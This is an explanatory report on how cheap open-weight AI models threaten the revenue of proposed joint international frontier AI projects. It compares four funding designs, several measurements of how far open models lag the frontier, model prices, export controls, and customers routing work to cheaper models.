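# Cheap open-weight AI models and the finances of a joint international frontier project

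## What is a joint frontier AI project, and who would pay for it?

A joint frontier AI project is an organisation in which several governments pool money, chips and researchers to develop advanced AI, with or without private companies. Some advocates expect paying customers to cover part of the cost, but AI companies give away models that are months behind the best, and customers who find those good enough have little reason to pay the project for a better one.

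### Frontier models, open weights and commoditization

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the numbers until the model predicts the data well. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Staying at the frontier keeps getting more expensive because much of developers' progress comes from using more computing power. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 think-tank report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that the largest training run of 2023 used roughly 10 billion times as much computation as the largest of 2010.

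Most frontier AI companies keep their models' weights secret and sell access, usually through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the seller's computers. Customers pay by use. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, and others can download and run them, subject to the licence. They then pay for chips and electricity but not for the model's training. The open-weight models that matter for a joint project are *near-frontier models*, which are months behind the best models but good enough for many paid uses.

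*Commoditization* is the process by which rival products become interchangeable, so that buyers choose on price. Suppose the joint project sells a model that checks insurance claims, and eight months later a company releases an open-weight model that checks them equally well. Any cloud provider can offer the free model, and competition among those that do pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. That price becomes the project's *price ceiling* for this work, the most it can charge before buyers switch. The project can match it, but would have almost no *gross margin*, the share of sales left after paying to run the model for customers. A commercial developer uses that margin to recover its *development cost*, the cost of researching and training the model.

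The project's potential earnings from claims-checking therefore depend on its *lead*, the period in which it can do something that no open-weight model can. Across the whole field, the *lag* is the number of months an open-weight model takes to match what a frontier model could do. For a project at the frontier, the lead and the lag are about equally long. A project that trails the best companies has a shorter lead, and possibly none, and two of the designs below would start well behind those companies.

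### Four designs

The most concrete proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation, describes the note as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined strictly as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can do, more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. It would be based on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought prefers Intelsat to the more usual comparisons with CERN or the Manhattan Project because it thinks people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce, and less for war or science.

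In Forethought's proposal, members would own shares in the project. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which hold important parts of the chip supply chain. The United States would take 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Other governments, including China, and very large companies could buy a further 23%, though companies would get no vote. These shares would be sold in stages so that each sale could finance the next training run. The last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", members or not. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Countries in good standing could buy API access, and members would share the profit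 in proportion to what they invested.

Europe's version is more of a laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the 2024 report, followed it with an institutional blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Members would be the EU and the associated states of the European Economic Area, joined from the start by Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The institution would research and build trustworthy general-purpose AI, and would devote at least a quarter of its resources to foundational research. It is a frontier project mainly in aspiration, because the blueprint requires only that it could "one day" push the limits of the most capable systems. Juijn and colleagues had already advised the EU against trying to beat American companies at their current methods.

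The bill is €30–35 billion over three years. Juijn and colleagues built their figure of €31.5 billion from the bottom up:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips"
- €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling
- €5 billion for the links between chips
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year
- €1.5 billion for energy
- €1 billion for other operations

Nearly four fifths of the estimated cost is hardware and buildings. The Centre for Future Generations chose the number of chips in 2024 to be competitive with leading companies by 2026, and the estimate is now dated. The Centre reported that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

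The EU, member governments and private partners would pay most of the cost in advance. The institution would also earn money by licensing its closed models to trusted companies that run them for customers, renting out spare chips, and giving companies that fund particular programmes part of the intellectual property. The Centre for Future Generations calls these three income streams less predictable than the upfront money and recommends budgeting conservatively for them.

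*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint company for "middle powers", including Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Singapore and Britain, which have each paid for national AI efforts too small to compete. Each country would contribute a national entity, perhaps a private firm such as France's Mistral or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. These would combine into a "Public AI Company" modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker, which would build frontier models and sell them through a single API. Governments would support it with equity stakes, preferential access to public data and computing, and purchase commitments.

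Tan and colleagues think the company should begin by building local demand for existing open models, because the world has plenty of good-enough ones for now and a $2 billion training run is the wrong first product. They also observe that private firms are abandoning pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of training), partly because open models reduce their margins, and they see this as an opening for a public entrant. But the entrant would face the same low margins. Their appendix partly answers this problem with the example of a public utility, whose regulator lets it earn a fixed return on its infrastructure (here, the computing clusters) but no profit on the commodity it delivers. However, a water company can count on its customers because they have nowhere else to go, whereas an AI utility's customers could download a substitute.

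Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sketches the loosest design in his blog post *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He imagines merging the leading efforts of many companies and countries into one civilian project. Ideally the United States would lead it from the beginning and allies that matter for security and chips would join early, and he hopes every country would join eventually. The members would first design highly secure chips and data centres, then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for scaling. After that, they would build AI well beyond human level and distribute it, or weaker "distilled" copies of it, around the world. Members would contribute largely in kind. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would raise its share to 3%, and so on, with some pledges taking effect only once enough others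 had signed. Brundage leaves open whether the project would sell anything, though he calls commercialisation a key question and suggests early spin-offs, some of them commercial, to maintain political support.

### Where the money would come from

These plans draw on sources of income that behave quite differently when a free rival turns up.

An *assessed contribution* is a payment that each member government owes under an agreed formula, however much it uses the project. A cheaper rival does not change the amount owed, though it may affect whether a government wants to stay. The original CERN shows that government money alone can sustain an institution. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes it as publicly funded by 23 member states and says that its direct government contributions and legal status shield it from political pressure. None of the four designs contains such a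 formula. The Centre for Future Generations' design comes closest, since every member would have to pay and full members would pay substantially more than partial ones.

Investment shares raise money before the project has anything to sell. Holders get a claim on later profit, and in Forethought's scheme governments also get votes. Strategic motives can be enough to fund the early rounds, but prospective buyers of the next part of that 23% will be able to look at the project's accounts.

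The project's *revenue base* is the paying customers and sales that would cover its costs, as distinct from government contributions. Access and licences both lose value as soon as an open-weight model does the same job. Compute rental should hold up better, because anyone running an open-weight model also needs chips, and a rival that takes the project's API customers might rent chips from the project. Juijn and colleagues argue that if Europe has already missed its chance, it can fall back on renting the clusters to companies and academics short of computing power, and so recoup most of the infrastructure spending. That was a judgement about the shortage of 2024. The Centre for Future Generations puts the average lifespan of AI chips at four years, so this fallback is worth less each year that the project waits to use it.

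Under a guaranteed purchase, or advance market commitment, a government promises in advance to buy a product. Tan and colleagues, who report that European states made such commitments to Airbus, want public services to have incentives to use the Public AI Company's model. A guaranteed purchase protects the project's income for as long as the promise lasts. It also shifts the cost of commoditization to hospitals and ministries, which would keep paying the project's price even when a free model was available.

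| Design | Payments by member governments | Investment shares | Sales | Guaranteed government purchases | Dependence on customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Money or in-kind services, in return for equity | Main source, partly sold in stages | API access | None proposed | High once investors expect a return |
| Centre for Future Generations | Main source, paid upfront | Possible, from private partners | Model licences, spare compute, industry-funded programmes | None proposed | Low for three years, then uncertain |
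| Tan and colleagues | Loans or appropriations possible | State equity stakes | Main aim, through one API | Yes, through public services | High from the start |
| Brundage | Government investment; companies pool computing power and staff | Not specified | Undecided, apart from some spin-offs | None proposed | Unknown |

The Public AI Company openly relies on customers. Tan and colleagues want its long-term success to depend on whether it can compete with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek, and they call for a planned shutdown if it fails to scale.

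Forethought's proposal also depends on profit, though this is easier to miss because equity pays for the early training runs. A share of profit is one of the main things a member gets for its money, along with influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips. Forethought expects American leaders to bear very large costs for strategic reasons if they think AI will make technology advance explosively fast. If they think of AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet, sharing the cost counts for more in their decision to join. Forethought thinks something close to the second case is more likely, and weak finances would do the most harm in that case.

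The costs are very uncertain. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends in computing continue, while Tan and colleagues cite a projection that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The two figures are hard to fit to a single trend, and Forethought does not explain how it reached its estimate. Even $1 billion would be a lot to recover from a product that is only months ahead of its competitors.

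In the European plan, sales start as a supplement to public funding, but two things could make the project depend on them more heavily. First, the Centre for Future Generations concedes that the initial €35 billion cannot sustain operations indefinitely. It asks for long-term public commitments, citing CERN, whose members sign up for at least seven years. If governments decline, licences and rentals would have to fill the gap. Second, Europe might borrow the initial sum. Juijn and colleagues think it unrealistic to take the money from the existing EU budget, and one alternative they consider is joint borrowing of the kind the EU used during the pandemic. Because lenders want repayment, they write, the institute would then have to be designed to pay for itself. The laboratory's exposure to commoditization could therefore be slight or severe, depending on how finance ministers choose to fund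 it before it opens.

### What a monopoly on AGI leaves outsiders free to build

Commoditization requires someone outside the project to build a substitute. Forethought's proposal goes furthest towards ruling that out, because it would give the project at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI. Forethought ranks this second among its requirements, behind political feasibility. Its reasons concern safety and don't include revenue. A developer with no close rival could slow down at dangerous moments, and Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. The developer could also push ahead first with the less militarily and economically valuable uses of AI, ban the most dangerous ones, and guard its weights more easily. The monopoly would be a selling point for Washington, which would largely control it, but Forethought counts the concentration of power among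 its main hesitations about the whole idea.

However, a monopoly on AGI is much narrower than a monopoly on useful AI. Forethought's draft treaty would restrict only training runs above 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Juijn and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about 10^25, so anyone could still train models with up to about a hundred times GPT-4's computation and publish the weights.

The line also measures effort, and the same effort produces more capability each year as methods improve. Juijn and colleagues note that in 2024, some 16 months after GPT-4, OpenAI released a small model that seemed comparable to the original GPT-4 at a price 100 to 200 times lower. Price is only a rough guide to efficiency, and they point out that OpenAI had to build the big models before it could build the small one. Developers can also train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, which is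 called distillation, and Tan and colleagues say that it undermines even closed business models. A project that sells API access would be selling rivals answers they could use to train their own models.

Forethought expects this drift and lets the project move the threshold as methods improve. The project would then set the limit on what its competitors may build. Lowering the threshold for safety would also protect the project's sales, so customers denied a cheaper model might reasonably wonder whether safety or sales was the main reason.

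The note gives two different rules for training above the line. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, they may train larger models if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The looser rule fits better with the rest of Forethought's series, where a companion note argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI research, partly to get industry on board. But the looser rule is much worse for the project's finances. Private companies could sell very large models for law, medicine or customer service, or give them away, and the project's exclusive product would be an AI that does AI research, which it has strong reasons to keep off the market.

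A country that rejects the draft treaty's terms and trains models above the threshold without permission loses its good standing, and with it all AI-related trade. This penalty is much heavier for a company that wants to sell its models abroad than for one that gives them away. The treaty has no clause on whether people in member countries may download weights published elsewhere, and restricting training does not remove weights that people have already downloaded.

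The other designs restrain outsiders less, or not at all. Neither the Centre for Future Generations nor Tan and colleagues ask American or Chinese companies to stop anything, so both projects would compete with every near-frontier model those companies chose to release. Brundage expects most smaller models, projects and companies to fall outside his project's scope, and early on there might be no international law obliging countries outside the project to stop frontier development. He also suggests publishing the weights of the project's weaker models, once it has scaled its AI safely, as one way to spread the benefits, which would add to the supply of open models.

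## How close are open-weight models to the frontier, and how much cheaper?

All four designs leave outsiders free to publish strong models, so the project's sales depend on how soon those models catch up and how little they cost to use. Researchers who measured the lag in 2026 mostly estimated it at four to ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from their choice of tests.

### Matching dates and task lengths

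Open-weight models trailed the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI (2026). Epoch combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model released by then and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day in question.

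The estimated lag depends on what counts as "not significantly better." Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI re-estimated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the resamples. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

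The second method compares models by the length of task they can complete. METR, an American non-profit, estimates how long its test tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's data for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in what it calls a simplified reproduction, and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in September.

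A lag in months translates into a difference in task length. Suppose the longest task a frontier model can handle doubles every *D* months. An open model that is *L* months behind can handle what the frontier could handle *L* months ago, so the frontier model's tasks are longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete, their horizon, doubles every 5.5 months. If open models lag by *L* = 4.4 months, closed models' horizon is 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so its open counterpart would have one of about seven. Mozilla concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks shorter than eight hours and that neither can do tasks longer than twelve. This oversimplifies, because a model fails at many tasks shorter than its horizon and succeeds at some longer ones.

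The factor is sensitive to *D*. If frontier task length doubled every four months, the same lag would make frontier tasks 2.1 times as long, so a given lead in months produces a larger gap in task length when progress is faster.

The formula also assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate, whereas Mozilla's fit has open models' horizons doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Planning on that would be unwise, because METR has tested few open models. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026), a LessWrong post, noted that the last Chinese model METR had evaluated was Moonshot's Kimi K2, from November 2025. Its horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of a Claude model released more than eight months earlier.

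### Tests that developers have not seen

Developers can train a model on questions that resemble a public benchmark, and open-model developers seem to do this more than closed-model developers. Ihle and colleagues compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are not published. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long an open model took to reach each threshold after a closed model had. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, crossed them 4.3 months later.

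The current lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Ihle and colleagues found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. Some of the gap on private benchmarks may be an artefact, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. The team had Claude Opus 4.7 make the first judgement on which data points to accept, then checked its choices and overruled some.

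The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reached a similar figure for a single model. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. The developer's own results put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to them before seeing the results.

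DeepSeek's model did well on material that anyone can practise. It scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, and slightly beat Opus 4.6 on a science benchmark. It did much worse on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5.

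CAISI combined its results using item response theory, a method from exam marking. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving the same task.

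CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls meant to slow Chinese AI, so it has some institutional interest in finding a wide gap. But Ihle and colleagues got a similar answer from a mostly different set of private tests. Epoch AI now also warns that its four-month figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. The newer findings on its *Open-weight models* (2026) page include a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

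Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a single number doesn't show where the gap lies. His *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) describes open models as very far behind on a few "out-of-distribution" benchmarks, meaning tasks unlike the training data. They are also less robust in use, coping worse with long documents and needing more frequent restarts. He still calls them strong and far closer to the frontier than many people expected.

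His explanation is that developers can learn to train coding models from the huge amount of public code, but the leading companies are now moving into law, accounting and healthcare, where the useful data is private. They pay very large sums for practice environments where models attempt realistic work, and trailing companies later buy the same environments at a steep discount. Mozilla found a similar pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of models that build web pages, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat it by 92 points on professional knowledge work. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means evaluators would prefer Fable 5 in about 63% of pairings.

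By contrast, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the time open models take to catch up halves with every era of language models. It divides their history into three eras and measures each with its own tests, most of which the researchers ran themselves. An open model took 8.5 months to match the first closed model of the "reasoning" era. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. Three eras make a short trend, and the second drop is only about half, even with Opus 4.5 as the starting point. The researchers' firm, SemiAnalysis, also still prefers Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on the firm's own tests.

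The table converts each lag into task length using Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months. The conversion is rough because only Mozilla measured the lag in task length.

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months | Frontier task length relative to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | 4 (6 on the stricter test) | 1.7 (2.1) |
| Mozilla | Task length | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Tests of agents | 4.8–6 | 1.8–2.1 |
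| Epoch AI | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 | 2.1–2.4 |
| CAISI | One Chinese model, partly on private tests | 8 | 2.7 |
| Ihle and colleagues | Private benchmarks | 8–10 | 2.7–3.5 |

Most of these figures give the age of the closed model that today's best open model has just matched. A joint project would want to know how long the model it releases today will stay unmatched, which can be a different length of time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could yet say how long it would stay unmatched.

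The private tests are probably the better guide for planning, because paying customers bring problems that developers have not trained on. On that basis, the project could expect a lead of perhaps seven to ten months on unfamiliar work and less on coding, if its own model started at the frontier.

### What the models cost to use

Sellers usually charge per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), with separate prices for what the customer sends and what the model writes. The discount on open models varies a lot depending on which closed model they are compared with. Mozilla reported that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, at 60% of the price. Against Fable 5, the gap was two points and the open model cost 30% as much.

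Both comparisons set an open model against an expensive flagship. Closed developers also sell small, cheap models, and CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with one of similar ability, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, at the developers' prices of spring 2026:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | GPT-5.4 mini (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent to the model | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text sent again and kept in memory | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
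| Text the model writes | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Neither model is cheaper on every listed price, and token prices can mislead because one model may use more tokens to finish the same job. CAISI therefore compared the full cost of tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than the other model's. So open weights are only part of what limits the price the project can charge. If every open model disappeared, a small closed model would still cap the price of ordinary work not far above today's level.

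Mozilla estimates that the cheapest GPT-4-class model now costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost less than four years ago, so the price halved every seven or eight months. If the trend held, the market price of a given ability would fall about 26-fold during a project that took three years to build and sell a model.

Prices moved less uniformly in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues described sellers handing out "usage resets", which give subscribers a fresh allowance before the old one would have renewed. These cut the price for heavy users without changing the list price. But on 16 August DeepSeek raised its price for the text its models write by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla had recorded. Rival hosts can offer the same weights, so DeepSeek could sustain the increase only if they couldn't undercut it by much. Its old price may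 have been too low to cover the cost of running the models, in which case spring prices exaggerate how cheap open models can stay.

Open weights are free, but the hardware to run the largest models is expensive. These models have roughly two trillion parameters, which fill two terabytes of memory at one byte each, so serving even one customer takes many linked chips. Smaller models need less hardware but are less capable. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten index points below the top, and the best for a single chip scored 23 below.

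Someone also has to run and maintain the models. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla, 27% named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 26% security or legal compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. Open models reached production (everyday use in a real product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

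Many users avoid this work by paying someone else to host the model. Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, sell cheap coding subscriptions to models that anyone could download, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes strong demand for them. The price ceiling is therefore what a host charges, which is low but well above zero. The exception is narrow, repetitive work, where a company can adapt a small open model that is perhaps 100 times cheaper to run than the best closed one. A joint project could hardly compete for that work.

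### Who gives the weights away

Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot and Z.ai, supply most of the best open models. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them.

Training these models costs hundreds of millions of dollars and brings in nothing directly, as Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* observed in 2025. The companies gain trust and attention instead. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), openness has won them global adoption and brand recognition at the expense of revenue. They hope to sell subscriptions and other services to the users they attract.

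China benefits too, because open weights have let its AI spread abroad without an export licence and give it some leverage over countries that build on them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Japan's government helped to pay for Rakuten AI 3.0, which turned out to be based on a DeepSeek model, and for another model based on Qwen. Singapore's flagship model also uses Qwen. Tan and colleagues list both countries as possible members of their Public AI Company, and both have already built on free substitutes for the models it would develop.

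Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. It also promised to publish the weights of its stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presents this as competition with China. In Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), he argues against restricting foreign open models and wants American ones to be the best in the world. The usual commercial explanation is that Meta makes its money from products that need AI, so it gains if AI becomes cheap. Interconnects doubts that this motive can last when staying competitive costs billions of dollars.

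Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has a stronger reason to publish open models, such as its Nemotron family, because people who run open models need chips. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that Nvidia also doesn't want to depend on a few giant AI companies that could design their own chips.

France's Mistral has published model weights since 2023, but at least its earlier large models were well behind the frontier. Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scored 121 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the GPT-4 released 13 months earlier. OpenAI and Google also release open models alongside their closed ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out two days before GPT-5 and scored nine points lower, so a company can publish a useful model and keep a better one to sell.

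### What could end the supply

The most immediate threat is a rule that two Chinese ministries proposed on 16 October 2026, which would require a licence to export the core technology of large AI models, including their weights. It would cover any model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but that four, including Kimi K3, exceeded the parameter threshold.

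The draft export controls may prove mild. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's note on the revised export list, says the ministry has proposed automatic licences for open-source releases. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that access through an API would remain outside the restrictions. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters already had to register covered technology as of 20 November, but the final scope was unsettled. Even under a strict version, foreign customers could still buy access from Chinese companies. That would still undercut a joint project, though the Chinese companies would control the prices.

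Companies may also choose to stop releasing open weights. Alibaba kept its best model closed in the spring of 2026, which Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes to business strategy. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba also released its latest flagship Qwen without weights in November. A post on Interconnects predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models would show three to nine months later.

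The US government considered banning Chinese models in the summer. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) found strong resistance from entrepreneurs and investors who feared depending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mozilla reports that the government declined to act. But on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. A data centre now needs a licence to give them more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese developers are already short of computing power, so the rule could lengthen their lag behind the frontier without stopping anyone from publishing models. Lambert regards the November resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a major setback for American open models.

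None of this would take back the weights that people have already downloaded. If every developer stopped publishing tomorrow, a joint project could expect a growing lead over the open models of late 2026, but hosts would keep selling access to those models for little more than the cost of running them.

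## Which customers leave when a cheaper model is good enough?

Few customers stop using a frontier model altogether. Most keep it for their hardest work and move the rest to a cheaper model, so a joint project could keep nearly all its customers and still lose most of its sales.

### How routing splits up the work

*Routing* means sending each task automatically to the cheapest model judged able to do it. Companies usually do this through a gateway, a service that connects their software to many developers' models at once. Vercel, an American company that hosts web applications, runs one of the largest. The busiest workloads on it use more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. A typical system works like this:

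1. A task arrives, such as an email that needs a reply.
2. The software judges how hard the task is. It may follow a fixed rule, such as sending all email sorting to a cheap model, or ask a small model to classify the task.
3. A cheap model tries the task.
4. A program, a second model or a person checks the result.
5. If the result fails the check, the software sends the task to an expensive model, and the customer pays for both attempts.

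Suppose a company has 100 tasks that would cost $1.00 each on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much, according to an AFP report that TechCentral.ie carried in October 2026. Assume that Kimi uses as many tokens as Opus and gets 80 of the 100 tasks right, that each check costs five cents, and that Opus always succeeds. The average cost per task is

*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *e*

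where *c* is the price of the cheap attempt, *v* the cost of checking, *p* the share of tasks that the cheap model gets right, and *e* the price of the expensive model. That comes to 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.20 × 1.00, or 75 cents.

The company saves a quarter of its bill, but Anthropic's sales to it fall by four fifths, from $100 to $20. Anthropic could win the easy work back by cutting its price, *e*. Routing no longer saves the company money once *e* falls to (*c* + *v*)/*p*, which is 69 cents here, so that is the most Anthropic can charge and still keep all of this customer's work.

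Many open models are much cheaper than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lindy, a startup that sells an AI assistant, found that DeepSeek's V4 model cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet for managing inboxes and calendars. Lindy is one of several firms in a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. The table compares the half-price model with one at a tenth of the price.

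| 100 tasks | Open model at half the price | Open model at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by the open model | $50 | $10 |
| Checks | $5 | $5 |
| 20 failures redone by Opus 5.5 | $20 | $20 |
| Customer's total ($100 without routing) | $75 | $35 |
| Price per task at which Opus would win back all the work | 69 cents | 19 cents |

Anthropic has a reason to cut its price to compete with the half-price model, because 100 tasks at 69 cents bring in $69 before the cost of running its own model. Winning all 100 tasks back from the much cheaper model would bring in about $19, slightly less than Anthropic earns from the 20 hard tasks alone, for five times as much work. In that case, it makes sense for a frontier seller to give up the easy tasks.

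When the two prices are close, the savings are easily lost. Kimi's would disappear if it needed 50% more tokens than Opus, and according to the Journal, the best closed models can sometimes complete complex work with fewer tokens. Routing to the half-price model also saves money only if each check costs less than 30 cents. That is realistic for new code, which a program can test for almost nothing, but not for a contract that a lawyer has to read.

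The Journal's sources claimed savings of up to 95% on some work. The report put the price per token of Anthropic's Fable 5 at more than 50 times that of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Even at that ratio, and even if checking the output were free, a 95% saving requires the cheap model to succeed on about 97 tasks out of 100. That success rate is believable for sorting email but much less so for difficult programming.

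### What customers have done so far

Vercel publishes the most detailed monthly figures. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) provides the April and June figures below, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) provides those for July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported the August figures, and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* reported those for September.

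| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | 71% | About 23% |

AFP reported 13% for April, and Vercel warns that it may revise figures for earlier months. The shares up to July also count only four Chinese developers that serve their own models, so they leave out open models from Meta, Google and others.

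Anthropic seemed largely unaffected at first. It took 61% of spending in June and 65% in July, and AFP reported nearly two thirds for August. Total spending on the gateway grew by 37% in July, so customers spent almost 50% more on Anthropic's models than in June, even though open models handled more than a third of the text that month. By Vercel's November report, however, Anthropic's share had halved since December to about 32%, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Such a fast fall may partly reflect a change in how Vercel counts. OpenAI's share rose from about 9% to nearly 15% over the same period, so some of the money went to another closed developer.

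The July report contains the best evidence that customers were switching. The average price per token fell by 13.6% because customers chose cheaper models. Vercel calculated that it would have barely moved if they had kept June's mix. Among heavier users, the teams with over 10 million tokens in both June and July, three quarters shifted at least a tenth of their usage between models. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, but another quarter paid at least 20% more per token than before.

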